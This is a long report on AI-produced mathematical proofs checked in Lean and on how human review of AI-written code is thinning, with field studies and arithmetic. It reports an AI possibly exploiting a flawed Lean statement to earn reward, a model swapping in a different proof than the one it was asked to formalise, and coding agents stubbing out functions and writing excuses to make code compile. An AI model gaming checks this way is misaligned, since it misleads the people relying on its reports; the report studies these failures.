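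Suppose someone wants to formalise the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, like 11 and 13. They write that for every number *N* there are two different primes *p* and *q* above *N* with *p* − *q* ≤ 2. But Lean's ordinary counting numbers have no negatives, so Lean evaluates 11 − 101 as 0. Any two different primes therefore satisfy the condition if *p* is the smaller one, and Lean will accept a short proof of a trivial fact. An AI system rewarded for proofs that Lean accepts could find this loophole without anyone intending it to.

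The post on Xena sets out four tests for a claim that Lean has verified a proof: the formal statement must be right, the code must compile, it must prove that exact statement, and the underlying proof must be valid. It adds that nobody had systematically applied these tests to OpenAI's October release. The 45% of papers with some Lean code are therefore not all equally safe to trust.

The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean: if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. A number theorist can read this in a minute, though they also have to trust the definition of the zeta function behind it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work on the Lean library Mathlib. This was 20 months before Alpöge's announcement,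 so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit his proof.

### Who has confirmed the Riemann proof?

Press reports conflict on whether anyone outside Alpöge's team had confirmed that the formal statement matched the actual problem. Binayak Dasgupta says in the Hindustan Times that nobody had reported doing so. His article quotes a post of 24 November, so it was written no earlier than that, but outsiders had already reported this confirmation on 21 November.

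*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 21 November 2026) certifies both the statement and the proof and goes through all four tests. Experts in Lean and number theory had already examined the library's statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's statement, and several checkers accepted the exported proof.

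Using several checkers mattered because Lean itself can have bugs. The post on Xena mentions an earlier bug that affected Lean's soundness, its guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs. A small part of Lean called the kernel decides whether each step follows. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people have written kernels in several programming languages, and that different kernels are unlikely to share a bug. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect one.

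Individual mathematicians repeated the work. Andrew Sutherland at MIT compiled every file and found that the proof assumed only Lean's three standard axioms. He also checked whether the proof could be used to prove other statements equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which is a good test of whether the formal wording means what it should. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports the same result from his own check at the University of Waterloo and explains why the formal theorems state the intended problems. He ran his check with Claude Code, which is Anthropic's own tool, but he has published the scripts so that anyone can repeat it.

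By early December, outsiders had confirmed both the statement and the proof as thoroughly as current software allows. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Before recognising a solution, the institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Dasgupta's doubts still apply to a 79-page paper on Navier–Stokes that Alpöge published the same day with Tristan Buckmaster. That proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

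### A paper and its code can contain different proofs

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that Lean's check of OpenAI's code for the Navier–Stokes result doesn't mean that Lean has checked OpenAI's paper. Mathematicians who want to understand the result will read the paper, not the code, and may assume that Lean has checked what they are reading.

They begin with a school-level example, the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 that product is −1, but the expression is 1. They asked the model to write the argument as a Lean proof. The model used the right factors instead, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might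 have concluded that the original argument was sound.

They found two similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work:

- One lemma estimates the size of the solution to an auxiliary equation. To control *m* derivatives of the solution, the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, and the code uses *m* + 5. The paper adds up terms that shrink like 1/*k*³, and the code uses terms that shrink like 1/*k*⁴, which costs an extra derivative. The paper therefore claims something stronger than Lean has checked.
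- Another part of the paper gives an upper bound for the effect of pressure. The code proves a different bound by a different argument, and its bound depends on a quantity that the paper's version does not contain. Neither bound can simply replace the other.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. According to the *Hindustan Times* report on the company's secrecy, OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. That reply largely concedes the point, because Lean would then have checked only one of them, and the proof in the paper would still need human referees.

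The mismatches arise because an AI system that translates a proof keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. If a step in the original is wrong or hard to formalise, the system can finish with any other valid proof of the theorem. Lean has no access to the original argument, so it can't detect the change.

Bastounis and colleagues also have a theorem about faithful translation in general. Ordinary mathematical writing can be ambiguous, and resolving an ambiguity may depend on the answer to a hard computational problem. Wentworth's example, deciding for every program whether it halts, is at the lowest level of an infinite hierarchy of increasingly hard problems. A machine that could solve every problem at one level still could not solve all the problems at the next. The theorem shows that resolving ambiguities in general is harder than the problems at every level.

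Like his example, the theorem covers every possible case. It does not show how often translation fails in practice, and most published lemmas are far less ambiguous than the worst case. The two examples from OpenAI's paper are better evidence of a practical problem, though the researchers searched for mismatches and do not estimate how common they are. GPT-6 Astra described each mismatch for them in little more than three minutes, but they still call the manual checking delicate and very time-consuming.

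### How long would it take to read 17 million lines?

At 5 seconds a line, a person would need about 23,600 hours to read 17 million lines, or nearly 12 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. A careful code reviewer, working at 200 lines an hour, would need more than 42 years. One of the independent checkers that Sutherland ran accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

The figure of 12 years overstates how much a number theorist would have to learn, because much of the code may not be new. Alpöge's proof uses no library except MathLib, so where MathLib lacked a known theorem they needed, he and Claude had to formalise it, whereas a paper could cite it in one line. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that AI agents turned the roughly 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million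 lines of Lean, or some 2,100 lines a page. At that rate, the Riemann proof would correspond to about 8,000 pages.

When Alpöge tried to produce a version in ordinary language, it came to more than 250,000 pages, about 30 times as many. He did not release it, and called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The comparison is rough because lines per page can vary a great deal between subjects and authors.

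The formal proof also became shorter. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a rewritten version that proves the same five theorems.

| Version | Lines of Lean | Reading time at 5 seconds a line |
|---|---|---|
| Original (20 November) | about 17 million | about 23,600 hours, or 12 working years |
| Readable edition (25 November) | about 300,000 | about 417 hours, or 10 working weeks |
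| Compact edition (25 November) | about 76,000 | about 106 hours, or under 3 working weeks |

Rubinstein and Sutherland checked the compact edition within days and it passed, so the original was more than 200 times longer than it needed to be. Sernau and his colleagues made the readable edition four times as long as the compact one, which fits the earlier point that the shortest version of a proof isn't always the easiest to follow.

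None of these times include the time it takes to understand the proof. A mathematician can read a line in five seconds but may need an afternoon to work out why it is there.

### What people understand of the Riemann proof

Mathematicians often use "digesting a proof" to mean finding its main ideas, simplifying it and learning to use those ideas elsewhere. This began within hours for the Riemann proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into 14 components and describes three main stages.

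1. The proof establishes an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes and their powers. The limit holds throughout stretches that begin as far along the number line as one likes.
2. A zero to the right of the line where the real part is 1/2 would make such a sum swing above this limit somewhere in those stretches. No such zero can exist.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each zero on the right of the line with one on the left. There are therefore no zeros on the left either, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on.

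The last two stages use methods that number theorists know well, but the first is difficult. It uses a chain of theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetrical function into another. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Alpöge explaining that Claude proposed making the chain about √*X* steps long for a sum up to *X*, or about 1,000 steps for a sum up to a million.

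Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from the upper limit, which it reduces to thirteen further claims. It proves none of these claims in full and takes the missing parts from the Lean code.

Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, published a much shorter account on 2 December. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes her six-page note, which she wrote with help from ChatGPT. She shows that it is enough to limit a weighted sum at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. A zero off the line would force the sum past the limit even at these widely spaced points. But she leaves the proof that the sum stays within the limit to Lean.

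So both accounts explain why the upper limit implies the Riemann hypothesis, but neither fully explains why the limit holds. Holtz's six pages are therefore not a condensed version of all 17 million lines. Both accounts also have the weakness that Bastounis and colleagues found in OpenAI's paper. Lean has checked the original proof but not the explanations written afterwards, and an AI system that helped to write an explanation could have changed the argument.

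### Answers and understanding

Mathematicians disagree about the value of a proof that has been checked but not understood. In September, before the Riemann proof, Cohn (2026) argued in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, that academic mathematics is about understanding and that answers are valuable mainly because of it. He says current AI models are much better at solving problems than at explaining their solutions, which are often cryptic and needlessly complicated. He considers an impenetrable solution "barely progress at all". His example is Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which, even if it is valid, has had little impact because other mathematicians could not absorb it.

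The comparison with Mochizuki fits the Riemann proof less well. Many mathematicians avoid relying on the abc conjecture because they don't believe that anyone has proved it, whereas James Maynard of Oxford was 98% or 99% certain that Alpöge's proof was correct. An established answer can be useful immediately. In 1976, Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that was sure to be right only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis held for Dirichlet *L*-functions. The test is now proven to be correct, and people can use it without understanding Alpöge's argument. The practical gain is small, because computer scientists have had another reliable test since 2002. Mathematicians have also written hundreds of papers and books about what would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, and their results no longer depend on an unproved assumption.

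But almost everyone had expected the hypothesis to be true, so confirming it was the least surprising thing a proof could do. Maynard said, "We really wanted to know why it was true." He also thinks the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it. Tao said in March that people prize the problem partly because solving it would seem to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. After the announcement, he said that the proof would take time to digest, but that there was at least a human author to consult.

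Alpöge can't yet answer every question about the proof. In his note, he admitted that he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them might make no sense. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge. Borrowing an image from the mathematician Daniel Litt, he compared Alpöge to someone who had found the proof in a library of every possible book and did not claim to have written it in the traditional way. Calegari wrote that "the work on RH can begin", and he still tells his students that the goal is understanding.

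Conrad's objection is reasonable as a complaint about manners, since Alpöge left other people with a great deal of work. But if Alpöge had waited until he understood everything, other experts could not have started on the proof. Sernau's version, Rubinstein's guide and Holtz's note all build on what he released. In the Yang–Mills case, by contrast, OpenAI has withheld its proof, so it gets attention for the claim while nobody outside the company can check or explain the proof.

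### Human capacity, poor writing or lack of time?

Poor writing accounts for some of the difficulty. Alpöge said the code "is full of garbage" and that he should have cleaned it up before posting. He also predicted that others would simplify the proof almost at once, and five days later they had made it more than 200 times shorter. Most of the original length must therefore have come from how he and Claude wrote the proof, and the difficulty it caused was not a limit on human capacity.

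Lack of time also matters. Finding the proof took about six weeks and confirming it took one day. Holtz's note appeared 12 days after the proof's release, which is too soon to expect specialists to understand a major proof. The longer-term problem is that AI systems can produce proofs faster than people can study them. If each of OpenAI's 722 papers took one mathematician two months to understand, the whole release would take 120 years of work. Cohn points out that mathematicians get less credit for explaining a discovery than for making one, so few have a strong incentive to do this work.

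Human proofs can also be long and unfinished. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft of more than 900 pages on the Riemann hypothesis without AI. He says it is far from ready, and nobody has formalised it. Mathematicians therefore have better grounds for believing the machine's proof, even though Masullo may be better able to explain his own.

Human capacity is harder to rule out as an obstacle to understanding the step that establishes the upper limit. Sernau removed most of the code, and Holtz and Rubinstein explained the more familiar stages, but what remains may still be difficult because it combines theta lifts with several other advanced subjects, and few people know all of them well. A group of specialists could divide the work, as Hardwig's physicists did. If a chain of √*X* steps follows one repeated pattern, people may be able to understand the pattern without following every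 step.

Rubinstein's thirteen claims are a fairly good test. If specialists prove them in ordinary mathematical language over the next year or two, then the obstacle was writing and time. If well-funded groups work on them for many years and can only repeat what Lean has accepted, that would be some evidence for a limit on human understanding. Alpöge expects the first outcome, and thinks most of his argument will turn out to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler one.

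### What these cases can show about other fields

Few other fields have anything like a proof assistant, partly because few have goals as exactly stated as the Riemann hypothesis. Doctors and engineers can still learn from these cases, because the difficulty of understanding a proof is separate here from doubts about its correctness. Mathematicians who struggle with Alpöge's proof are not struggling because they fear it is wrong. Understanding a proof takes work even when checking it takes almost no effort. In medicine or engineering, people often check a solution by following its reasoning, so when they cannot follow the explanation, they also lose a way to check the solution.

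These cases are weak evidence of how often AI solutions are hard to understand, because companies choose which problems to attempt and which successes to announce, and mathematicians pay most attention to the strangest proofs. People worried much less about understanding the unit-distance disproof, perhaps because nine people were able to read it.

Other fields have slower ways to check a solution without understanding it. A clinical trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows why, but it may take years, and it shows how likely the drug is to help patients like those in the trial. Alpöge's proof covers every zero of the zeta function, and a computer can recheck it in minutes.

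## Field data and surveys: people reviewing AI work in their jobs

Software teams rarely have anything as reliable as Lean to check their work, so developers traditionally read each other's code before it goes into a product. A developer opens a pull request (a proposed change to a shared program), and colleagues can comment on it, ask for corrections or approve it. Platforms such as GitHub record the time and author of each step, so researchers can observe what people do when AI systems write much more code, in addition to asking them about it.

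### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure was the number of merged pull requests (changes added to the main program) per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

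The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. AI may not account for the whole increase, because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it. He and colleagues compared developers with others at the company in the same month and estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.46.

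The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests and, judging by the medians, about three and a half times as many lines to read if they tried to read everything.

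### The arithmetic of a review queue

Suppose a team produces 40 changes a day and each takes 30 minutes to review properly. Reviewing them all would take 20 hours, but the reviewers have only 12 hours a day between them. They review 24 changes, and the backlog grows by 16 a day. After 20 working days, 320 changes are waiting, and a new one waits more than 13 working days for review. Unless the team can find another eight hours of reviewing time a day, it has three options.

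| Way out | What the team does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Review less closely | Spends 18 minutes on each of the 40 changes | 12 minutes of attention per change |
| Automate review | Leaves 16 changes a day to an AI reviewer | Human review of 40% of the changes |
| Produce less | Writes 24 changes a day | 16 changes a day |

Even the third leaves no slack, because changes don't arrive evenly. A day with 30 changes would leave six for the next.

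The company that He and colleagues studied took the first two ways out. The third would have worked against the target.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

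People reviewed more in total. The number of pull requests had roughly tripled, so 21% of the later total is about two-thirds more than 39% of the earlier one. But the number with no human review grew much faster, from 11 of every 100 earlier pull requests to about 99 of the corresponding 310 later ones.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong, or after only a glance. The AI reviewers may also have pointed out faults that a person would otherwise have mentioned. But we would expect these figures if reviewers had no time for more careful reviews.

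AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more comments from people but went through no more rounds of revision.

Nine in ten pull requests with a human comment were once finished within about 63 hours of the first saved change. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the equivalent figure peaked near 66 hours and then fell. He and colleagues conclude that careful human review had not become faster, and that the company recovered its speed by sending fewer changes through it.

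### What flat revert rates can show

Even so, the usual signs of trouble barely changed. Developers merged 85% of pull requests at the end, down from 91% earlier. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-authored change of their own than after merging their other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs.

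These figures are fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the AI-written code had regularly broken the product, the team would probably have had to undo many more changes. The merge rate is weaker evidence, because an approval means less when reviewers are in a hurry.

A team reverts a faulty change only if somebody notices the fault. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 changes are faulty and the team finds and reverts half of them. The revert rate is 2%. If 80 are faulty but the team finds and reverts only a quarter, the rate is still 2%. Users and monitoring software find some faults that reviewers miss, but a security hole may stay hidden for years. Reverts are also weak evidence of whether anyone understands the code well enough to change it later. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, serious incidents and problems with maintenance.

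### How typical is this company?

The company was an unusually favourable place for AI because it set no limits on spending for the tools and had many new projects. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. He and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

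*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers on public projects merged agents' pull requests faster on average than those written by people. People may give agents small, well-defined tasks, which could explain why this result differs from the longer review times at the company, where He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author.

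Many AI-written changes in public projects have no recorded review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of about 33,600 pull requests written by agents in popular projects had none, and agents had written 72% of the review comments on the rest. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests that a person had written with AI had no review or comment from anybody else. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got their AI-assisted work approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. But *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* notes that a maintainer can read a change without leaving a record, so the 61% and 79% figures are upper limits on how much went unread.

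*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* followed 224 organisations and found that reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time, even on changes with no detectable AI involvement. This suggests reviewers were paying less attention, but AI code can be wordy, which would lower the rate even if reviewers were just as careful. The organisations typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it.

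### Why much more code leads to few extra releases

Merging a change is only one step towards a product that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through several stages of production, and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. It distinguishes autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, from interactive agents, which write code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone. The table gives the increase associated with each kind of tool 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

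| What increased | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated |

Together, the three kinds of tool raised commits by about 180% and releases by about 30%. The comparison is slightly unfair because only the commit figure includes autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves. Excluding them, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

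Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further effort, such as a person's review. If the earlier output grows by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, the stage's own output grows by a factor of

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* measures how strongly the stage responds to a small increase in what it receives, and *σ* measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. They estimate that *σ* is 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. If *θ* is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

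Demirer and colleagues infer this bottleneck from the way the gains shrink, not from how long reviews took. Review by colleagues can't explain most of the shrinkage. With interactive agents, the increase had already fallen from 741% to 65% by the time developers opened a pull request, before colleagues would normally review the work. Demirer and colleagues suggest that wordy AI code may explain some of that early drop. Developers may also have spent time reading and correcting the code before showing it to anyone.

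Review could account for more of the later drop, from 65% to 20%, but so could other work. *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article by Eastwood, quotes the researchers as saying that developers must still test and polish a product and adapt it to market demand. Teams may also put more changes into each release. The effect on releases was still growing gradually during the study, so it may increase further.

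Demand can also be a limit. The researchers found more new applications in most of the four marketplaces they examined, including Apple's App Store, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Faster review would not increase demand for applications that nobody wants, and it could even lead to more of them.

Review is therefore probably one of several bottlenecks. The company in the first study eased it by reviewing less, and its merged pull requests per engineer more than doubled. He et al. had no release records, so they could not tell how much of the extra code reached customers.

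### How developers oversee agents

Review records leave out anything a developer does before the code exists. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at work, 12 of them every day. They found four kinds of oversight:

- Before giving an agent a task, developers set limits on what it could do.
- They worked out a plan with the agent.
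- They watched it work and stepped in when necessary.
- They reviewed the result.

Someone who has agreed a detailed plan with the agent may need less time to review its code, so oversight may have fallen less than visible review did. But planning can't reveal every mistake the agent makes when it carries out the plan, and developers in the study found agent-written code hard to review. Some dealt with this by treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

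Treating tests as a guarantee of correctness is risky, since the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* all passed the supplied checks. The interviews do not show how common it is for developers to treat tests this way. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the 17 participants, partly because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work. Most participants had at least seven years of programming experience, and less experienced developers may rely on tests even more.

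### Bun: tests in place of reading

The translation of Bun shows how much AI work a team can check with tests when the tests are very good. The original program had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner supervised the AI agents alone for the 11 days the job took, and he estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The AI work would have cost around $165,000 at the public price.

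For each piece of code, one copy of the model wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and another made the corrections. The two reviewing copies saw the translation but not the writer's reasoning, so they were less likely to adopt its assumptions. They caught errors that the compiler had accepted, including one that would have freed the same memory twice.

When Sumner noticed a recurring problem, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, when he asked the agents to make everything compile, they replaced some functions with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. A person supervising this way has to understand the code well enough to recognise a bad pattern, but doesn't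 have to be able to explain every line.

The tests could replace so much reading because Bun already had more than 60,000 of them, and they did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so the same tests worked on both the old version and the new one. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running, and he also read much of the new code side by side with the old.

In one of the 19 regressions, the tests passed despite a problem that a person reading the code might have caught. The original program allocated storage for file names in blocks of 2,048, while the new one used blocks of 64. This cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. A comment in the code described the 64 as a temporary stand-in, so a reader might have asked when it would be replaced.

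Anthropic began shipping the new version inside its coding tool, Claude Code, in June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his copy, which contained the number of a Bun version that was not yet fully released to the public. Sumner reports that, apart from a faster start, "barely anyone noticed" the change. That is encouraging for such a widely used program, but it has the same weakness as a flat revert rate, because people can't report faults they haven't noticed.

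Few projects have such a clear standard. The new Bun was supposed to do what the old one did, but the developers of a new product have to decide for themselves what the tests should require.

### What people say about trust and checking

Surveys cover many more workplaces than these studies. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. More than 70% of developers in the 2026 survey said they used AI every day, according to He and colleagues. It can be sensible to use a tool you distrust if you check its work, but even sceptical reviewers can run out of time when they have twice as many changes to read.

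*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using AI in their jobs. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. This fits the experiments in which experienced people caught more errors. But the survey relied on self-reports, and it can't show that confidence in the AI caused people to think less. They may have been confident because the task was easy and the AI usually got it right.

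In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, only 20% of AI researchers thought it more likely than not that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. The question was only about understanding, so a researcher could answer "no" and still expect people to check the choices by testing them, as Sumner did with Bun.

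### Why saying "I check it" is weak evidence

Suppose one developer misses 30% of the errors in AI-written code and another misses 70%, but both say in a survey that they always check it. Neither knows their own miss rate, and they may mean different things by "check", from running the tests to working through every line.

People can also be wrong about whether they understood what they read. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) points out that a programmer who changes unfamiliar code without AI has to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. A reviewer can approve an AI-written change that has already passed its tests without understanding it, and nothing will reveal the mistake at the time. Spinellis compares this with experiments in which people overestimated how well they could explain everyday devices, such as a sewing machine. He draws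 on general psychology and does not measure how often reviewers are mistaken, but his argument is a good reason to distrust reviewers' own accounts of how well they understood the code.

An organisation could estimate the share of errors its reviewers miss by having a second person review a sample of changes without seeing the first reviewer's comments. Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors and the second finds 25, including 15 that the first also found. The first reviewer found 60% of the errors that the second did. If that rate holds for all the errors in the sample, there are about 50, and the first reviewer missed about 40% of them. The estimate assumes that the two reviewers find errors independently. If they tend to overlook the same ones, the true miss rate is higher.

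## Field data: how fast institutions put AI results to use

A software company can release a program the day its reviewers approve it, but a new drug needs years of trials, and someone has to make a predicted material before it can be used. Finding a solution faster with AI may therefore shorten the total wait only a little.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time. The other parts limit the speed of the whole. The same arithmetic, now known as Amdahl's law, applies to any process whose steps follow one another. If a share *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

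1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

times faster. Take an imaginary drug that needs 4 years of discovery and 8 years of trials and approval. Discovery is a third of the total, so *p* is 1/3.

| Change | Discovery | Trials and approval | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | 1 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.4 years | 8 years | 8.4 years | 1.43 |
| Instant discovery | 0 | 8 years | 8 years | 1.5 |
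| Trials and approval twice as fast | 4 years | 4 years | 8 years | 1.5 |
| Instant discovery, and trials and approval twice as fast | 0 | 4 years | 4 years | 3 |

Halving the time for trials and approval would save as much as an AI system that found the drug instantly.

The law assumes that faster discovery leaves the later steps unchanged, but a better drug might need a shorter or smaller trial. The law also describes how long one drug takes to reach patients, not how many drugs reach them. Suppose one in ten candidates that enter trials is approved. If AI systems chose better candidates and two in ten were approved, patients would get twice as many new drugs from the same number of candidates, even though each drug still took eight years to test.

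### An AI-designed drug in trials

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs, and patients gradually lose the ability to breathe. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target protein, TNIK, and to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks it. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, identifying the drug candidate took 18 months. The first volunteer received a dose in November 2021. In July 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of Phase III, the large trials that regulators usually require before approval. Human testing before Phase III took about 55 months, three times as long as finding the candidate.

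The main evidence for the drug so far comes from a trial of 71 patients in China, divided among three doses and a placebo. After 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in those who took 60 milligrams once a day, and fallen by about 20 in the placebo group. GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate* reports that the other two doses produced no meaningful improvement. With only about 18 patients in each group and three doses tested, the best result may be partly due to chance. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, quotes the company's chief executive on what it would mean "if we outperform the standard of care", but nobody knows yet whether the drug will. Its trials are therefore a way to check the AI's solution, and it would be misleading to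 count all the time they take as a delay in using a correct one.

Some of this time is physical. Phase III trials for this disease usually follow each patient for about a year, because lung function declines slowly. But each patient in the earlier trial took the drug for only 12 weeks, a small part of the 55 months. The rest went on human work such as preparing trials, getting permission, finding patients and analysing results. A second early trial, in the United States, needed about 60 patients and was already enrolling them in 2024. That year, Insilico expected to finish the main measurements in February 2026. If those patients also took the drug for 12 weeks, the company must have expected to spend most of that time finding them.

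The approval process is easier to speed up than the disease. Scrip's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported in 2025 that Insilico would skip Phase IIb, a medium-sized trial often used to help settle the dose, and go straight to Phase III in China. This saves time but makes it more likely that a large and expensive trial will fail. Lack of understanding seems to have caused little delay. Chemists can read the molecule's structure, and regulators have approved many drugs before anyone knew how they worked.

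### Predicted materials

In November 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their AI system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. About 381,000 of them should be stable, meaning they are unlikely to break down into other compounds. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of these, or about one in 500.

The same week, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described a robotic laboratory called the A-Lab, which reportedly made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. At that rate, it would need more than 430 years to make everything on GNoME's list. Mixing and heating powders takes only hours or days per attempt. But a prediction gives the arrangement of the atoms without a recipe for producing it, and a chemist may need many attempts to find one.

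Identifying what comes out of the furnace also takes skill. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the A-Lab's measurements and concluded that it had made no new materials. They thought that in many cases the robot had made a known compound, with its atoms mixed more randomly than predicted, and the software had misidentified it as the new one. The A-Lab had therefore automated making materials before it could reliably check what it had made.

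The low number of confirmed materials is weak evidence that institutions are slow. Law hardly matters until somebody wants to sell a product, and most stable crystals have no known use, so chemists have no reason to make them all. A better measure would be how long it takes to make and test the few hundred predicted materials that look most promising for a particular use, such as batteries.

### Software flaws and patches

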